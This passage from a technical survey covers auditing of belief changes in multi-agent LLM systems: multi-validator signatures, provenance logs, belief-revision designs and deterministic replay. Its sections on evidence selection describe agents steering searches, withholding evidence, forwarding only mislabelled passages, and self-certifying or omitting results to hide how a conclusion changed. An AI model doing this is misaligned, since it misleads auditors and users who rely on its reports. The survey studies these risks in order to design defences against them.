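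To explain why the first agent changed its conclusion, an auditor needs a step-level log and claim-level checks in one record. The log can show that the agent received three messages and then ran a search, and the checks can show that the budget passage contradicts the claim. The survey found that few existing systems combine the two. More detailed logging would not fill this gap by itself, because an auditor or a checker still has to judge whether the evidence supports the claim.

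The survey also lists 25 benchmark entries. None tests the whole chain from evidence through tools, memory and messages to the final answer, and none includes a full set of correct links for scoring a system's graph. The descriptions of the observability and provenance systems the survey covers do not mention safeguards, such as a chain of hashes, against later changes to the log, so an outside auditor has to trust the operator.

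These findings cover a selection of the literature. Wang and colleagues started from 15 works and followed citations in both directions, but no second reader independently checked their classifications. Seventeen of the 71 works were preprints that had not been peer reviewed. Wang and colleagues also caution that systems absent from their tables may still exist.

### When several validators have to sign

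A single validator with a stolen key can approve any number of false tokens. Alqithami's remedy for important updates is to have $K$ validators and require signatures from at least $k$ of them. Repeated signatures from the same validator count once. If an attacker controls each validator independently with probability $p$, the probability of a false attestation is at most

$$\sum_{j=k}^{K}\binom{K}{j}p^j(1-p)^{K-j}$$

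When three of five signatures are required and $p=0.1$, the terms for three, four and five compromised validators are 0.0081, 0.00045 and 0.00001. Their sum is about 0.9%, compared with 10% for a single validator. Requiring all five signatures lowers the bound to 0.001%, but then one unavailable validator blocks genuine evidence. If each validator responds 90% of the time, at least three respond in 99.1% of cases, but all five respond in only 59%.

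The bound assumes that compromises are independent and that honest validators never sign the false statement. Compromises are not independent if three of the five validators run on one server. An attacker who controls that server can produce three signatures, so a 10% chance of a break-in means at least a 10% chance of a false attestation, and the extra validators add no security against that attack.

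The assumption about honest validators fails more easily. Suppose all five validators consult the council's page, which has a 5% chance of being wrong. When it is wrong, all five sign the same false statement, even though no attacker controls any of them. The probability of a false attestation is therefore at least 5%, even if the rule requires every signature. Five copies of one entailment model have the same problem, because they make the same errors on a given passage. Five different models may also share errors if they were trained on similar data, though less predictably.

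Alqithami states that his bounds do not cover such cases. A system can reduce the danger by using validators with different models and sources, and recording each validator's model and sources in its attestation. The provenance graph then shows when several signatures go back to a single page. In the library case, it would also show that the calculator's 12% is not a second source, since both of its inputs came from the budget passage. The graph would still not show weaknesses that the validators share from training.

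### Selecting evidence instead of forging it

Agents can also mislead with tokens that pass every check. Peers who write only "false" may lead an agent to search for "library budget cut debunked" instead of "library budget 2026". The search engine then returns mostly sceptical pages, and any of them can permit a change in the agent's top conclusion. Alqithami takes the tokens as given in his model, so his proofs do not cover how an agent finds them.

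Withholding or delaying evidence has a similar effect. An agent that finds both the budget page and a newspaper article repeating the 40% figure can forward only the article. It can also send the budget page one round after the group has settled on an answer. In Alqithami's design, neither tactic can cause a flip in a social-only event, but both can keep a wrong answer in place. A flip based on selected evidence can also look well supported.

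Repeated searching makes this worse, because it gives the labelling model more chances to err. Suppose the model has an independent 2% chance of wrongly finding a contradiction in each irrelevant passage. An agent that tries 20 irrelevant passages has a 33% chance of getting at least one false contradiction. If it forwards only one mislabelled passage, the log contains one search result with one label, and the auditor has no reason to suspect that the agent tried 19 others.

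The system should record every search, including those that found nothing useful. Each record should contain the query, the case it served, all the results in their original order, and which results the agent forwarded. An auditor can then spot one-sided wording in the queries and see which results were discarded. An agent that reports its own searches can leave some out, so the router has to run the searches itself or receive the records directly from the search tool.

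Alqithami suggests also checking that the search followed a policy published in advance, which could require searches for counter-evidence. For the library claim, the policy might require searching for both the claim and its negation, then passing the first ten results of each search to the entailment model. He has neither built nor tested this check. It would not help if the search index covered only one side of the dispute, and publishing the required queries would let an interested party prepare pages to match them.

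Recording the query also lets the auditor trace the search to the prompt before it, and so to the peers' messages. The auditor can then see what the agent had read when it chose its search terms, but not whether the messages changed those terms.

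## Designs for recording belief updates

Alqithami's router follows a belief revision contract, which specifies in advance which evidence permits which update. As long as the update for rounds without evidence leaves the top conclusion unchanged, a social-only event can't cause a flip. Several other designs from 2026 also record how an agent's position changes, but for other purposes, such as simulating debates or running experiments. They differ in who sets the new score, whether the system blocks updates that lack evidence or only makes them visible, and what an auditor can recompute.

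### Storing a reason with every belief

In 1979, Jon Doyle described a truth-maintenance system, a program that stored a justification with every belief, usually the other beliefs it rested on. When a belief lost its support, the program also withdrew the beliefs that depended on it, unless they had another justification. Johan de Kleer's 1986 version stored the sets of assumptions under which each belief held, so a program could compare several sets without starting again. In the library case, the conclusion "false" would rest on the council's budget page and on the 12% cut calculated from it. If the council withdrew the page, the system would withdraw the 12% figure and then "false". *TRACE* (Chang and Chang, 2026) counts these systems among the classical tools for revising a record when a premise fails.

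Language models make this harder. A truth-maintenance system held a belief only through its stored justifications, so removing a justification also removed its effects. But a withdrawn budget page may remain in an agent's context, or in a paraphrase that another agent has passed on. The reason an agent writes down may also differ from what produced its answer. Chang and Chang cite experiments in which models gave the same answer even after researchers cut short or corrupted their written reasoning. Someone or something also has to interpret ordinary sentences before a program can tell whether two of them make the same claim or contradict each other.

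### Computing the score from arguments

The Belief Engine, which Yang and colleagues built for simulated debates, resembles a truth-maintenance system in that it recomputes an agent's position from stored reasons. After each message, a language model extracts the arguments. The engine stores each one with its claim, its source, a polarity $p$ (+1 if it supports the proposition, −1 if it opposes it) and a strength $s$ between 0 and 1, which either the extracting model or a separate classifier assigns. If a new argument closely resembles a stored one on the same side, only the stronger of the two stays active. The engine then computes

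$$L=\sum_i p_i\ln(1+s_i\gamma_i),\qquad S=\frac{2}{1+e^{-L}}-1$$

over all active arguments. The stance $S$ runs from −1 (fully against) to +1 (fully in favour). For arguments the agent started with, $\gamma$ equals a setting $a$, called prior anchoring. For arguments from the debate, it equals $u$, called evidence uptake.

Suppose the news-checking agent starts with two arguments, of strengths 0.8 and 0.6, for the claim that the council cut its library budget by 40%, and $a$ is 0.5. Then $L=\ln 1.4+\ln 1.3\approx 0.60$ and $S\approx 0.29$, so "true" leads. Another agent then sends an opposing argument of strength 0.9. If $u$ is 1, $L$ falls by $\ln 1.9$ to −0.04 and $S$ becomes −0.02, so the conclusion flips. If $u$ is 0.4, $L$ falls by only $\ln 1.36$ and $S$ is 0.14, so "true" still leads.

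An auditor who has the stored arguments and both settings can repeat this calculation, or leave out one argument to see whether the stance would still have flipped. Merging similar arguments also limits the effect of repetition. Suppose three peers send the agent the same opposing argument with a strength of 0.5, and $u$ is 0.6. Counting it three times would put $S$ at −0.09 and flip the stance, but the engine counts it once, so $S$ stays at 0.17.

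However, an argument doesn't have to contain any evidence. Yang and colleagues deliberately accept anecdotes and rhetorical framing, and their classifier was trained on crowd ratings of argument quality, not on checks of truth. A persuasive message without a source can therefore cause a flip in a social-only event. The log would show which argument was responsible, but the engine would not block it. An extraction error that gets the polarity wrong also reverses the update. The engine got the polarity right 96.9% of the time on messages that each contained one clear argument.

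The two settings worked as intended in 15-round debates on compulsory voting, which used an earlier version of the update. An agent running on GPT-4o-mini started with a stance of about +0.93 and ended at +0.81 with $u$ at 0.2, but at −0.49 with $u$ at 1. This result mostly confirms that the formula works, since the formula sets the stance. A separate test is more informative for an auditor because it checks whether the agent's messages match its stance. The model that writes the messages receives the stance as an instruction, which it could fail to follow. When another model rated the text without seeing the stance, its ratings had a correlation of 0.96 with the assigned values.

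Yang and colleagues also compared the rule with human behaviour, using DEBATE, a dataset of online discussions that includes each participant's private opinion, recorded before and after the discussion. For 2,495 participants, they started the engine at the person's initial opinion, fed it the messages the person had received, and compared its final stance with the person's final opinion. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) on the scale from −1 to +1. The simple evidence sum adds a fixed multiple of the net evidence to the initial opinion. The three subgroups exclude 174 participants.

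| Participants | Number | Assuming no change | Simple evidence sum | Belief Engine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2,495 | 0.489 | 0.488 | 0.466 |
| Moved with the extracted arguments | 542 | 0.718 | 0.689 | 0.395 |
| Moved against them | 400 | 0.737 | 0.765 | 0.662 |
| Did not move | 1,379 | 0.000 | 0.037 | 0.006 |

For all participants together, the engine reduced the error by only about 5%. The improvement in the second row is much larger, but the researchers got it by grouping people by how their opinions had actually changed and then fitting $u$ and $a$ to each group, so nobody could have chosen those settings before the discussion. The third row matters more for audits because it shows that a log of arguments can leave a person's change of mind unexplained. Of the 942 people who moved with or against the extracted arguments, 42% moved against them. The engine avoids this problem for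 its agents only by imposing a stance on them, so its log doesn't show what the underlying model would have concluded by itself.

Li and colleagues let the model propose a change and use a formula to limit it. Their belief graph stores each belief's strength and uncertainty, the evidence behind it, the reliability of the sources and a score for how open the belief is to manipulation. When an agent proposes an update, the system traces the evidence to its origin. It refuses to commit the update if it can't find the origin or if the overall quality of the evidence, $Q$, is below a minimum. Otherwise, the belief's strength can change by at most

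$$B=\eta\,Q\,(1-w)(1-r)$$

where $\eta$ is a fixed scale, $w$ is the uncertainty of the belief and $r$ measures how much the message relies on pressure, such as urgency or appeals to authority.

Suppose $\eta$ is 1, $w$ is 0.3 and the agent proposes to lower the strength of "true" by 0.35. With good evidence and little pressure ($Q=0.8$, $r=0.1$), the limit is 0.50, so the system allows the whole change. With weak evidence and more pressure ($Q=0.3$, $r=0.5$), the limit is about 0.11, so the system lowers the strength by only that amount. Oddly, the formula allows smaller changes to more uncertain beliefs, although in Bayesian updating uncertain beliefs usually change the most.

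Small permitted changes can add up to a flip, so the system also compares the accumulated change with the total evidence. It also treats sources with a common origin as dependent. In a four-round prototype test without any defence, an agent running on GPT-4o-mini accepted 74 of 240 manipulative updates. The full system accepted none of them and blocked none of 219 legitimate updates. When Li and colleagues removed both extra checks, it accepted 74 manipulative updates again, so the remaining checks made no difference to the total. But the researchers had built the attacks largely around repetition, shared sources and gradual change, which the extra checks detect. They leave forged origins to later tests.

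### Leaving the judgment to the agent

Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026), in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, let the agent choose how far to revise its probability for a hypothesis, because no formula can determine in advance how much an unexpected experimental result should change a scientist's mind. Under their Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, a research agent registers each hypothesis with a prior probability and a written reason. After a test, it attaches the result, notes whether the result supports or refutes the hypothesis, and states a revised probability with another reason. For computational and analytical results, it must also certify that the set-up was adequate and the result valid. If it doesn't, the registry logs the result but leaves the probability unchanged. The agent can declare a hypothesis supported only at a probability of 0.8 or above, and refuted only at 0.2 or below.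 The registry links entries in a chain of hashes and provides no way to overwrite earlier ones.

In one example, a hypothesis started at 0.35, fell to 0.16 after one piece of evidence and ended as refuted. Converting these probabilities to odds shows that the agent treated the evidence as about 2.8 times as likely if the hypothesis was false as if it was true. An auditor can calculate this ratio and ask whether the evidence justifies it, but can't recompute the 0.16 because the agent stated it without a calculation. The registry blocks a revision with no evidence attached, but the agent certifies its own results, so a revision based on poor evidence goes through if the agent certifies that evidence.

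Takahara and Mizoguchi tested the protocol on three questions about which crystal structures a simulation model favours, and why. An agent running on GPT-5.5 proposed between 10 and 20 hypotheses per question and settled all of them. Evidence moved beliefs across 0.5 in both directions. The agent's belief in one hypothesis rose from 0.45 to 0.83 after two tests, while its belief in an explanation that looked plausible from textbooks fell from 0.50 to 0.14. The final rules correctly predicted which structures the simulation favours for compounds the agent had not yet examined, though they may not hold for real materials.

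For one question, the researchers also compared an agent using the protocol with one that planned its work without it, running each three times. The planning agent spent 83% of its classified steps on tests and none on explicit belief updates. With the protocol, a belief update directly followed evidence 78% of the time. The study's design accounts for part of this difference, because only the agent using the protocol had a tool for recording probabilities, and the researchers counted each use that changed a probability as an update.

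Two other findings are more worrying for an auditor. First, every hypothesis with a prior above 0.7 ended as supported. Takahara and Mizoguchi leave open whether the agent gave high priors only to good hypotheses or didn't test them severely enough. Second, how complete the registry is depends on the model. In one run, GPT-4.1 proposed three hypotheses and ran computations but never attached the results to any of them, so anyone who read only the registry would conclude that no testing had taken place. The researchers suggest replacing self-certification with automatic checks or an independent auditing agent. So far they have tested only single agents, with no peers pressing for a revision.

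The protocol scores each hypothesis separately, so several can be above 0.8 at once. *Output Discipline Sets the Floor* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) instead has the agent compare all candidates in a matrix with one row per candidate answer and one column per piece of evidence. The agent marks each cell "support", "oppose" or "irrelevant", and for "oppose" it must name the contradicting evidence. A candidate survives if more items support it than oppose it and at least one key item supports it. The agent may reach a conclusion only if at least half of the candidates have failed, and then chooses the survivor with the most support.

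Suppose two newspaper articles repeat the 40% figure and the budget page contradicts it. A simple count favors "true" two to one, even if one newspaper copied the other. If the budget page is the only key item, "true" fails. An auditor can recount the cells and see which new column changed the outcome. But the cells contain the model's own judgments, and the matrix rules are only instructions in its prompt, so the model can break them, though the record can show when it does.

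Liu and colleagues tested their full procedure, which includes the matrix, on 200 diagnostic cases from traditional Chinese medicine. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score for naming the syndrome rose from 0.289 to 0.556, entirely because the model produced a usable answer more often. The score of Qwen3-32B, which already produced usable answers reliably, fell from 0.551 to 0.464. In a separate test with Qwen3-4B, adding the matrix did not improve the score, so the reason to use it is the record it leaves. That record was incomplete in a pilot with 539 insomnia cases, where 93.5% of the reasoning traces compared candidates one by one but only 41.0% cited the diagnostic standards in the system's knowledge base.

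### Requiring a record before anything changes

An auditor who sees only a probability of 0.16 can't tell that the whole conclusion depends on whether a budget page is a draft. To address this, Chang and Chang's TRACE keeps a detailed record of the argument, with fields for the claim and its type, the premises, the evidence, the objections, the tests that failed and the evidence still missing. Another field holds the warrant, the assumption that connects the reasons to the claim. Each record contains a verdict, such as accept, revise or defer. The central rule is that no durable change, such as saving a memory or approving a plan, may happen without a record that contains a verdict.

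For the library claim, the record might list "the page shows the final budget" as its warrant and proof of the council's vote as missing, so the verdict would be "defer". A separate component reads the record and decides whether to publish "false". It must not treat an incomplete record as acceptance, and it must add its decision to the record. Chang and Chang separate the verdict from the decision so that a high-stakes user can hold back a claim that a low-stakes user would accept.

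Chang and Chang's proposal is mostly a specification. It defines the fields, the interface that checks and stores records, and an eight-stage procedure for writing them. They also refer to a companion implementation that enforces the central rule, but make no performance claim. In their main example, which is an illustration rather than an experiment, a prediction model assigns high confidence to a flood-rescue plan although the model's own reliability scores are poor, so the system requests a drone observation and then approves a different route. They specify a benchmark and a test of the full cycle from record to action, but leave that test to future work.

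A language model can fill in many of the fields, so it may partly audit itself. Chang and Chang reply that separate, typed fields make its output checkable, and that users have to measure how reliable each stage is. Until they do, a valid TRACE record shows that the required fields are present and well formed, but not that the warrant is sound.

Sterling (2026), in *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies*, uses a simpler log and proves more about it. A human expert first writes an ontology, a structured description of the field, and a language model derives the agents' roles and the system's rules from it. Each agent sees only part of the system's state and can only propose changes. A central meta-agent checks every proposal against the rules, and it alone can change the state or write to the log. Each decision produces exactly one log entry, and if the meta-agent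 refuses a proposal, it names the rule the proposal would have broken. For example, if two agents share a $100,000 budget and propose spending $45,000 and $60,000 at the same time, each amount is within budget alone, but the meta-agent sees both proposals and can refuse one.

The proofs show that the rules always hold and that the log accurately records every decision, even if the agents hallucinate or an attacker manipulates them. They don't cover badly chosen rules, and Sterling warns that real software still has bugs. In the version with a human supervisor, the supervisor can override a rule. The working code covers healthcare billing and the disclosure of security flaws, not belief updates. A rule that forbids any flip without a validated token would make the meta-agent work much like Alqithami's router.

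### What each design blocks and what an auditor can recompute

Suppose the three peers from the opening case write only "false". The Belief Engine would probably find no argument to extract and leave the stance unchanged. If the peers added "the ministry has denied it", the stance could change. The belief graph would defer or reject the update because it couldn't trace the denial to a source. Under the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, the agent would have to attach something as evidence, and it might attach and certify its own analysis of the peers' answers. A TRACE record could list the ministry's statement as missing and defer the change.

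| Design | Who sets the score | Update without evidence | What an auditor can recompute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief revision contract | Router, by rules fixed in advance | Cannot cause a flip | Belief states and the licence for each flip |
| Belief Engine | Formula, from extracted arguments | Visible only | Stance, from the arguments and two settings |
| Belief graph | Agent proposes, formula limits | Blocked | Size limit, if the log holds its inputs |
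| Hypothesis Evolution Protocol | Agent | Blocked if nothing is attached; otherwise visible | Sequence of updates and threshold checks, but not the probabilities |
| Evidence matrix | Count of the agent's judgments | Visible | Winning candidate, from the cells |
| TRACE (as specified) | No belief score; the record carries a verdict | Blocked without a record; the reading component decides the rest | Whether each change has a record, and its verdict under the stated policy |
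| Single-writer log | No belief score; the meta-agent accepts or refuses | Blocked only if a rule requires evidence | Each decision, from the proposal and the rules |

Recomputing a score can reveal an arithmetic error or an altered log, but it repeats any mistake in the inputs. In most of these designs, a language model turns text into an argument, a matrix cell or a warrant, so the log should keep the input and the model version for each judgment, as it does for entailment labels.

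### Choosing a design

The Belief Engine is the best fit for simulations of debate or public opinion. People do change their minds without documents, so a simulation that blocked such changes would be unrealistic. Researchers can also state exactly how open or stubborn they made each agent. They should publish $u$ and $a$ with their results and, given the DEBATE figures, should not present simulated changes as predictions of what particular people will think. Yang and colleagues have tested only two-agent discussions, so larger groups need separate validation.

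The Hypothesis Evolution Protocol is better suited to scientific work, where the agent has to interpret results that nobody anticipated. Someone other than the agent should certify the evidence, and hypotheses with high priors should get the hardest tests. The laboratory should compare the registry with the raw tool logs to find results that the agent never attached. When the possible answers are known from the start, as in many diagnoses, an evidence matrix makes rival explanations easier to compare.

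High-stakes decisions, such as medical and financial ones or a published verdict that could ruin someone's reputation, require a system that blocks unsupported changes before they take effect. A belief revision contract with a single writer for the log is the strongest starting point because both come with proofs, although those proofs depend on correct software and well-chosen rules. Designers can add the belief graph's checks for shared sources and accumulated small changes. They can also add TRACE's fields for the warrant and missing evidence without adopting all of TRACE, which is untested. In the library case, those fields would prompt an editor to ask, before the system published "false", whether the council had adopted the budget.

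## Reducing logs to a canonical trace and replaying them

An auditor often has to compare two records of a case, such as the operator's log and a regulator's copy, or the logs of two runs given the same evidence. Comparing them word for word rarely works. In the library case, one log may put a token's date before its type and another after it. Two messages from the same round may appear in either order, and a peer may write "false" in one run and "definitely false" in the other. When two passages would each permit a flip, one router may cite the first and another the second. A canonical trace is a log reduced by fixed rules so that records that differ only in these irrelevant ways become identical. The system still has to keep the raw log, because a detail the rules ignore may have influenced a model.

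### One form for the same data

Many systems store log entries as JSON, a text format for named fields. These two entries have the same content:

```
{"type": "passage", "case": 118, "score": 0.90}
{"score": 0.9, "case": 118, "type": "passage"}
```

A program reads the same three values from both, but the bytes differ, so the hashes differ too. Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman (2020), in *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)*, also known as RFC 8785, solve this with a single written form. A program removes optional spaces, sorts the fields by name and writes each number in one standard way. Both entries then become:

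```
{"case":118,"score":0.9,"type":"passage"}
```

The system hashes this form and can still send or store the original. RFC 8785 is an informational document rather than an internet standard, but newer proposals for agent logs build on it. For example, *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) applies it before linking log records in a hash chain. That proposal is an individual draft that was due to expire on 29 September 2026.

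JCS standardises how a program writes data, but it doesn't convert different values with the same meaning into one form. The number 118 and the text "118" remain different, as do "9 March 2026" and "2026-03-09". JCS also leaves the order of a list unchanged. *JCS Canonicalisation Discipline for Agentic-Payment Receipts* (Hopley, 2026) therefore requires a small set of normalisation rules before JCS, and each receipt has a field for the version of those rules. Designers of belief logs should similarly fix one date format and one way to write a missing value, and sort any list that represents a set, such as a tie between "true" and "false".

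Some lists should keep their order. *Actions with Receipts* (2026) uses receipts to link an agent's claims to passages, and each receipt lists evidence in the order the system selected it. The canonical form includes only fields that the format declares, so a stray debugging note can't change the hash. The format gives a passage's start and end positions in characters but hashes its bytes. An auditor who counted positions in bytes could extract the wrong text, because a letter such as "é" is one character but two bytes.

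### Which messages have an order

Timestamps from different machines are unreliable for ordering messages because their clocks may disagree. In 1978, Leslie Lamport defined an order that needs no clock. *What Distributed Computing Got Wrong* (2026) states it as three rules. Events within one process are ordered as they happened. Sending a message comes before receiving it. If *a* comes before *b* and *b* before *c*, then *a* comes before *c*. Two events are concurrent if these rules put neither before the other, so neither could have influenced the other through the recorded messages.

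Vector clocks record this order. Each agent keeps a list of counters, one for every agent in the system. It adds one to its own counter at each event and attaches the list to every message it sends. When it receives a message, it also raises each of the other counters to the received value if that value is higher. *The Computer System Trail* (2026) describes these steps and the rule for comparing two lists.

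Suppose agents A, B and C all start with the clock (0, 0, 0). B sends A the answer "false" with the clock (0, 1, 0), and C sends A the same answer with (0, 0, 1). Each clock is higher than the other in one position, so the messages are concurrent. If C instead reads a copy of B's message before answering, its clock becomes (0, 1, 1) on receipt and (0, 1, 2) when it sends "false". That clock is at least as high as B's (0, 1, 0) in every position, so B's message came first.

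The second case is weaker support for "false" because C may have copied B. The clock shows only that C had the opportunity to do so, and it doesn't capture influences outside the log, such as a web page that both agents read. Lamport's original clock, which gives each event a single number, could not establish even that opportunity. *Lamport's Arrow of Time* (2026) explains that a smaller vector always means an earlier event, while Lamport's numbers only give one sequence that is consistent with the true order.

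The canonical trace needs a rule for ordering concurrent messages. A simple one is to look at the messages whose predecessors are already in the list, add the one whose sender comes first alphabetically, and repeat. B's message then precedes C's in every canonical trace, whichever arrived first. Since this order is arbitrary, the raw log should preserve the observed order, which may have affected how a model read its prompt. The debugging system in *Repair or Resample?* (2026) likewise stores the dependencies between events separately from their observed order, because the same dependencies may allow several valid orders.

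Alqithami's router treats all the messages in a round as one event, so their order within the round doesn't affect its rules. Moving a message to another round can change the result. In Alqithami's worked example, a supporting token exactly reverses a contradicting one, unless both arrive in the same round, in which case the router applies only the contradicting token. If the score for "true" starts at 0.60, it returns to 0.60 when the tokens arrive in successive rounds but falls to 0.27 when they arrive together. A canonical trace therefore has to preserve the boundaries between rounds. Alqithami acknowledges that systems without fixed rounds need further formal work.

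### Choosing one witness and one certificate

In a belief revision contract, a trigger is the condition that must hold before the router applies a given update. The witness is the non-empty set of validated tokens shown to satisfy the trigger, and the certificate is the trigger and witness logged together. If no trigger holds or the router rejects a proposed update, it applies a fallback, such as moving all scores slightly closer to equal.

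Several witnesses may satisfy the same trigger. Suppose a trigger requires two contradicting tokens from different publishers, and three tokens have arrived: the council's budget page (t03), a newspaper report (t07) and the council's accounts (t12). The newspaper report can pair with either council document, so two correct routers may log different certificates. Alqithami prevents this by fixing a public order of token identifiers and choosing the first satisfying combination in dictionary order, here (t03, t07). The log also records which token fills which role, so a checker doesn't have to work it out.

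This rule requires each token to have the same identifier in both logs. If each system numbers tokens as they arrive, the budget page may be t03 in one log and t07 in the other. Using a hash of the token's type, content and origin as its identifier avoids this problem. The time should stay in a separate field, because a token that is fresh in one run may have expired in another.

Checking a logged combination is quick, but finding the first one may be slow. With 50 tokens and a trigger that involves three, a simple search may have to try 125,000 combinations. The rule also applies only to triggers that require certain tokens to be present. A trigger such as "more contradicting than supporting tokens" depends on everything that arrived. If one contradicting and two supporting tokens arrive, the contradicting token satisfies the trigger by itself, but the full event doesn't. A router therefore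 has to check the trigger against the full event as well as the witness. Alqithami's reference router uses the entire validated set as its default witness, which avoids having to choose one but can produce long certificates.

The remaining case is an update with no witness at all. Alqithami's rule for certificates is

$$\mathrm{can}(\ell,W)=\begin{cases}(\bot,\varnothing) & \text{if } W=\varnothing\\ (\ell,W) & \text{if } W\neq\varnothing\end{cases}$$

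where $\ell$ is the trigger, $W$ is the witness and $\bot$ stands for fallback. If a protocol applies an update because "three peers agree" and cites no tokens, the canonical certificate lists the step as fallback. The complete log keeps the original proposal and the router's decision.

### How a flip can hide under fallback

An auditor can use these rules to compare two protocols as well as two logs. Alqithami calls two protocols belief-equivalent if they always produce the same next belief state from the same current state and event, and audit-equivalent if they also produce the same canonical certificate.

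He then shows how to rewrite a protocol in a normal form in which every trigger requires evidence. The conversion adds the condition "and at least one validated token has arrived" to each trigger. It also changes the fallback to handle social-only events as the original protocol would have. If the original triggers have suitable witnesses and the contract's language can express them, the two versions are belief-equivalent and audit-equivalent.

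The proof has two cases. When a validated token has arrived, the added condition is true, so both versions select the same trigger, witness and update. When none has arrived, every trigger in the new version is false and its fallback copies the original behaviour. The original may still have used a trigger, but without validated tokens its witness is empty, so both canonical certificates record a fallback.

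The second case can mislead auditors. Suppose the original protocol has a trigger that lowers the probability of "true" from 0.70 to 0.35 when three peers agree on "false". In the normal form, every trigger requires evidence, but three answers of "false" without evidence still flip the agent's conclusion through the fallback. A third version also requires evidence for every trigger but keeps the original fallback, which in this example is a 10% pull towards equal probabilities. The table shows what each version does when the three peers write only "false".

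| Version | Canonical certificate | Score of "true" | Flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original protocol | Fallback, no witness | 0.70 → 0.35 | Yes |
| Normal form | Fallback, no witness | 0.70 → 0.35 | Yes |
| Evidence required, original fallback kept | Fallback, no witness | 0.70 → 0.68 | No |

All three certificates are identical, so an auditor who reads only the certificates would find nothing wrong with any version. The auditor also has to read the belief states and check that the top conclusion, including any ties, is the same before and after every fallback step. Alqithami states that the normal form preserves behaviour and doesn't make an unsafe protocol safe. The normal form is useful in practice because it gathers everything a protocol does without evidence into the fallback, where an auditor can inspect it.

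However, if a router enforces the contract by substituting the original fallback for every update that has an empty witness, the original protocol behaves exactly like the third version. An auditor who receives a contract "in normal form" should therefore ask which fallback it uses.

### Comparing what evidence reached each agent

An evidence exposure trace lists the validated tokens that each agent received in each round and leaves out the messages' wording and senders. Alqithami proves that two runs with the same exposure traces produce the same belief states in every round if the runs meet certain conditions. They must have the same initial scores, contracts and context. The triggers, updates, fallback, choice of witness and router's decisions must depend only on the validated tokens, and the router must accept only correct certificates.

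Suppose agents A, B and C each start with "true" at 0.60, and C holds a budget page that contradicts the claim. C sends the page to B in round 1, and B forwards it to A in round 2. As before, a contradicting token divides the odds of "true" by four, and the fallback pulls the scores 10% towards equality.

| Agent | Received in round 1 | "True" after round 1 | Received in round 2 | "True" after round 2 |
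|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No validated token | 0.59 | Budget page | 0.26 |
| B | Budget page | 0.27 | No validated token | 0.30 |
| C | No validated token | 0.59 | No validated token | 0.58 |

In another run, A and C also exchange messages, and A insists in both rounds that the claim is certainly true. If the budget page takes the same route at the same time, every number in the table stays the same. In a third run, C sends the page to both A and B in round 1, and nobody forwards it. A then ends at 0.30 instead of 0.26, because the pull towards equality now comes after the evidence, not before it. Two traces therefore match only if they have the same tokens in the same rounds.

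In C's row, the top conclusion stays "true" even though C supplied the evidence, because the trace, as defined, counts only tokens that arrive in messages. A sensible system would also include an agent's own search results in its event. C would then receive the page in round 1 and follow the same path as B. The log has to record which convention the system uses.

The conditions exclude many plausible contracts, such as one that accepts evidence only from one trusted sender. If the same passage comes from someone else, the set of tokens is the same but the router applies the fallback, so a trace without senders doesn't show why the outcomes differ. Alqithami's remedy is to record a sender's authority as a validated token if it is supposed to affect the outcome.

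He also tested the result on 2,000 pairs of events with the same tokens but different senders, wording and stated confidence, and every pair of updates matched. This confirms that his program ignores those fields but doesn't test how a language model responds to them. In a live system, A's insistence might change what B searches for next, which would give the two runs different exposure traces.

The reduction also can't be reversed. Wang and colleagues point out that the same is true of graphs that show only how evidence bears on claims. Different runs can produce the same graph, so you can't tell from it how the agents worked. An exposure trace is enough to compare belief states under the stated conditions, but investigating the agents' behaviour requires the underlying log.

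### What replay needs

Replay means recomputing the sequence of belief states from the recorded inputs. Alqithami writes each step, for one agent, as

$$b_{t+1}=F(b_t,X_t,c_t,r_t)$$

Here $b_t$ is the current belief state, $X_t$ is the full set of received tokens with their labels, and $c_t$ is the public context, including the time. The last term, $r_t$, covers any routing or validation choices that the other inputs don't determine. If $F$ is deterministic, the initial state and the inputs for each round determine every later state. The table shows how a replay can fail when something is missing.

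| What the log must contain | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Initial belief state | Every later score starts from the wrong value |
| All validated tokens received, with labels | The replay misses tokens that the update used but the witness omitted |
| Context and time | A check against today's date rejects a passage that was fresh at the time |
| Contract and validator versions | A changed threshold turns a contradiction into a neutral label |
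| Random choices and router errors | The replay accepts a token that the router overlooked |
| Rounds that ended in fallback | The replay leaves out changes in confidence |

The second row is the easiest to overlook, because a certificate looks like a complete explanation. In Alqithami's counterexample, an agent receives tokens $a$ and $b$. Token $a$ alone satisfies the trigger, so the witness is $\{a\}$. But the update depends on both tokens, and sets an answer's score to 0.6 when it receives $\{a,b\}$. Suppose it would set the score to 0.4 for $\{a\}$ alone. With two candidates, an auditor who replays the step from the certificate would then get the wrong top conclusion, even though the certificate is valid. Witnesses are sufficient for replay only if the update and the router's decisions depend on nothing but the witnesses and the logged context.

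Replay also requires the original program code and settings. Alqithami checked a fast version of one simulation against his reference router on two of 400 trials, and all 14,400 numerical updates and acceptance decisions matched exactly. This is encouraging evidence that independent programs can reproduce such a record, but the simulation used synthetic tokens, and he doesn't present the check as a general proof that the code is correct.

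### Recomputing the record or running the model again

Replaying the router's updates requires no language model, because the log already contains the tokens and labels. To retrace the agents' steps as well, an auditor can rerun the surrounding program and insert each recorded model reply and tool output where the original call occurred. *Repair or Resample?* describes software that captures these exchanges without changing how the agents work. With the rerun, the auditor can check whether the program passed the right messages to the right agents, but not whether the model would give the same replies today.

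Rerunning the model requires its complete input. *Validation-driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* (2026) introduces a set of 10,056 recorded sessions with 241,674 model calls. Each record contains the full messages, tool definitions and settings, so researchers can send the same requests again. The researchers report that none of the existing formats they compared kept enough structured content to do this. Even their format doesn't record which agent delegated work to which, and their replay program infers dependencies from content and timing. Auditing belief changes would require logging those links explicitly.

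Identical requests can still produce different replies, even without random sampling. Setting the "temperature" to zero removes the sampling, because the model then always chooses the most probable next token. Small numerical differences remain because computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the total. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. If two tokens are almost equally probable, such a difference can change which one the model chooses, and the rest of the reply may then diverge.

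*The Token Not Taken* (2026) recounts an explanation by researchers at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, for why this happens on shared servers. A server processes several users' requests in a batch, and the batch size can change the order of the additions. The calculation may be repeatable for a given batch, but the user can't control which other requests are in it. Fixing the random seed doesn't help because the seed controls only the sampling.

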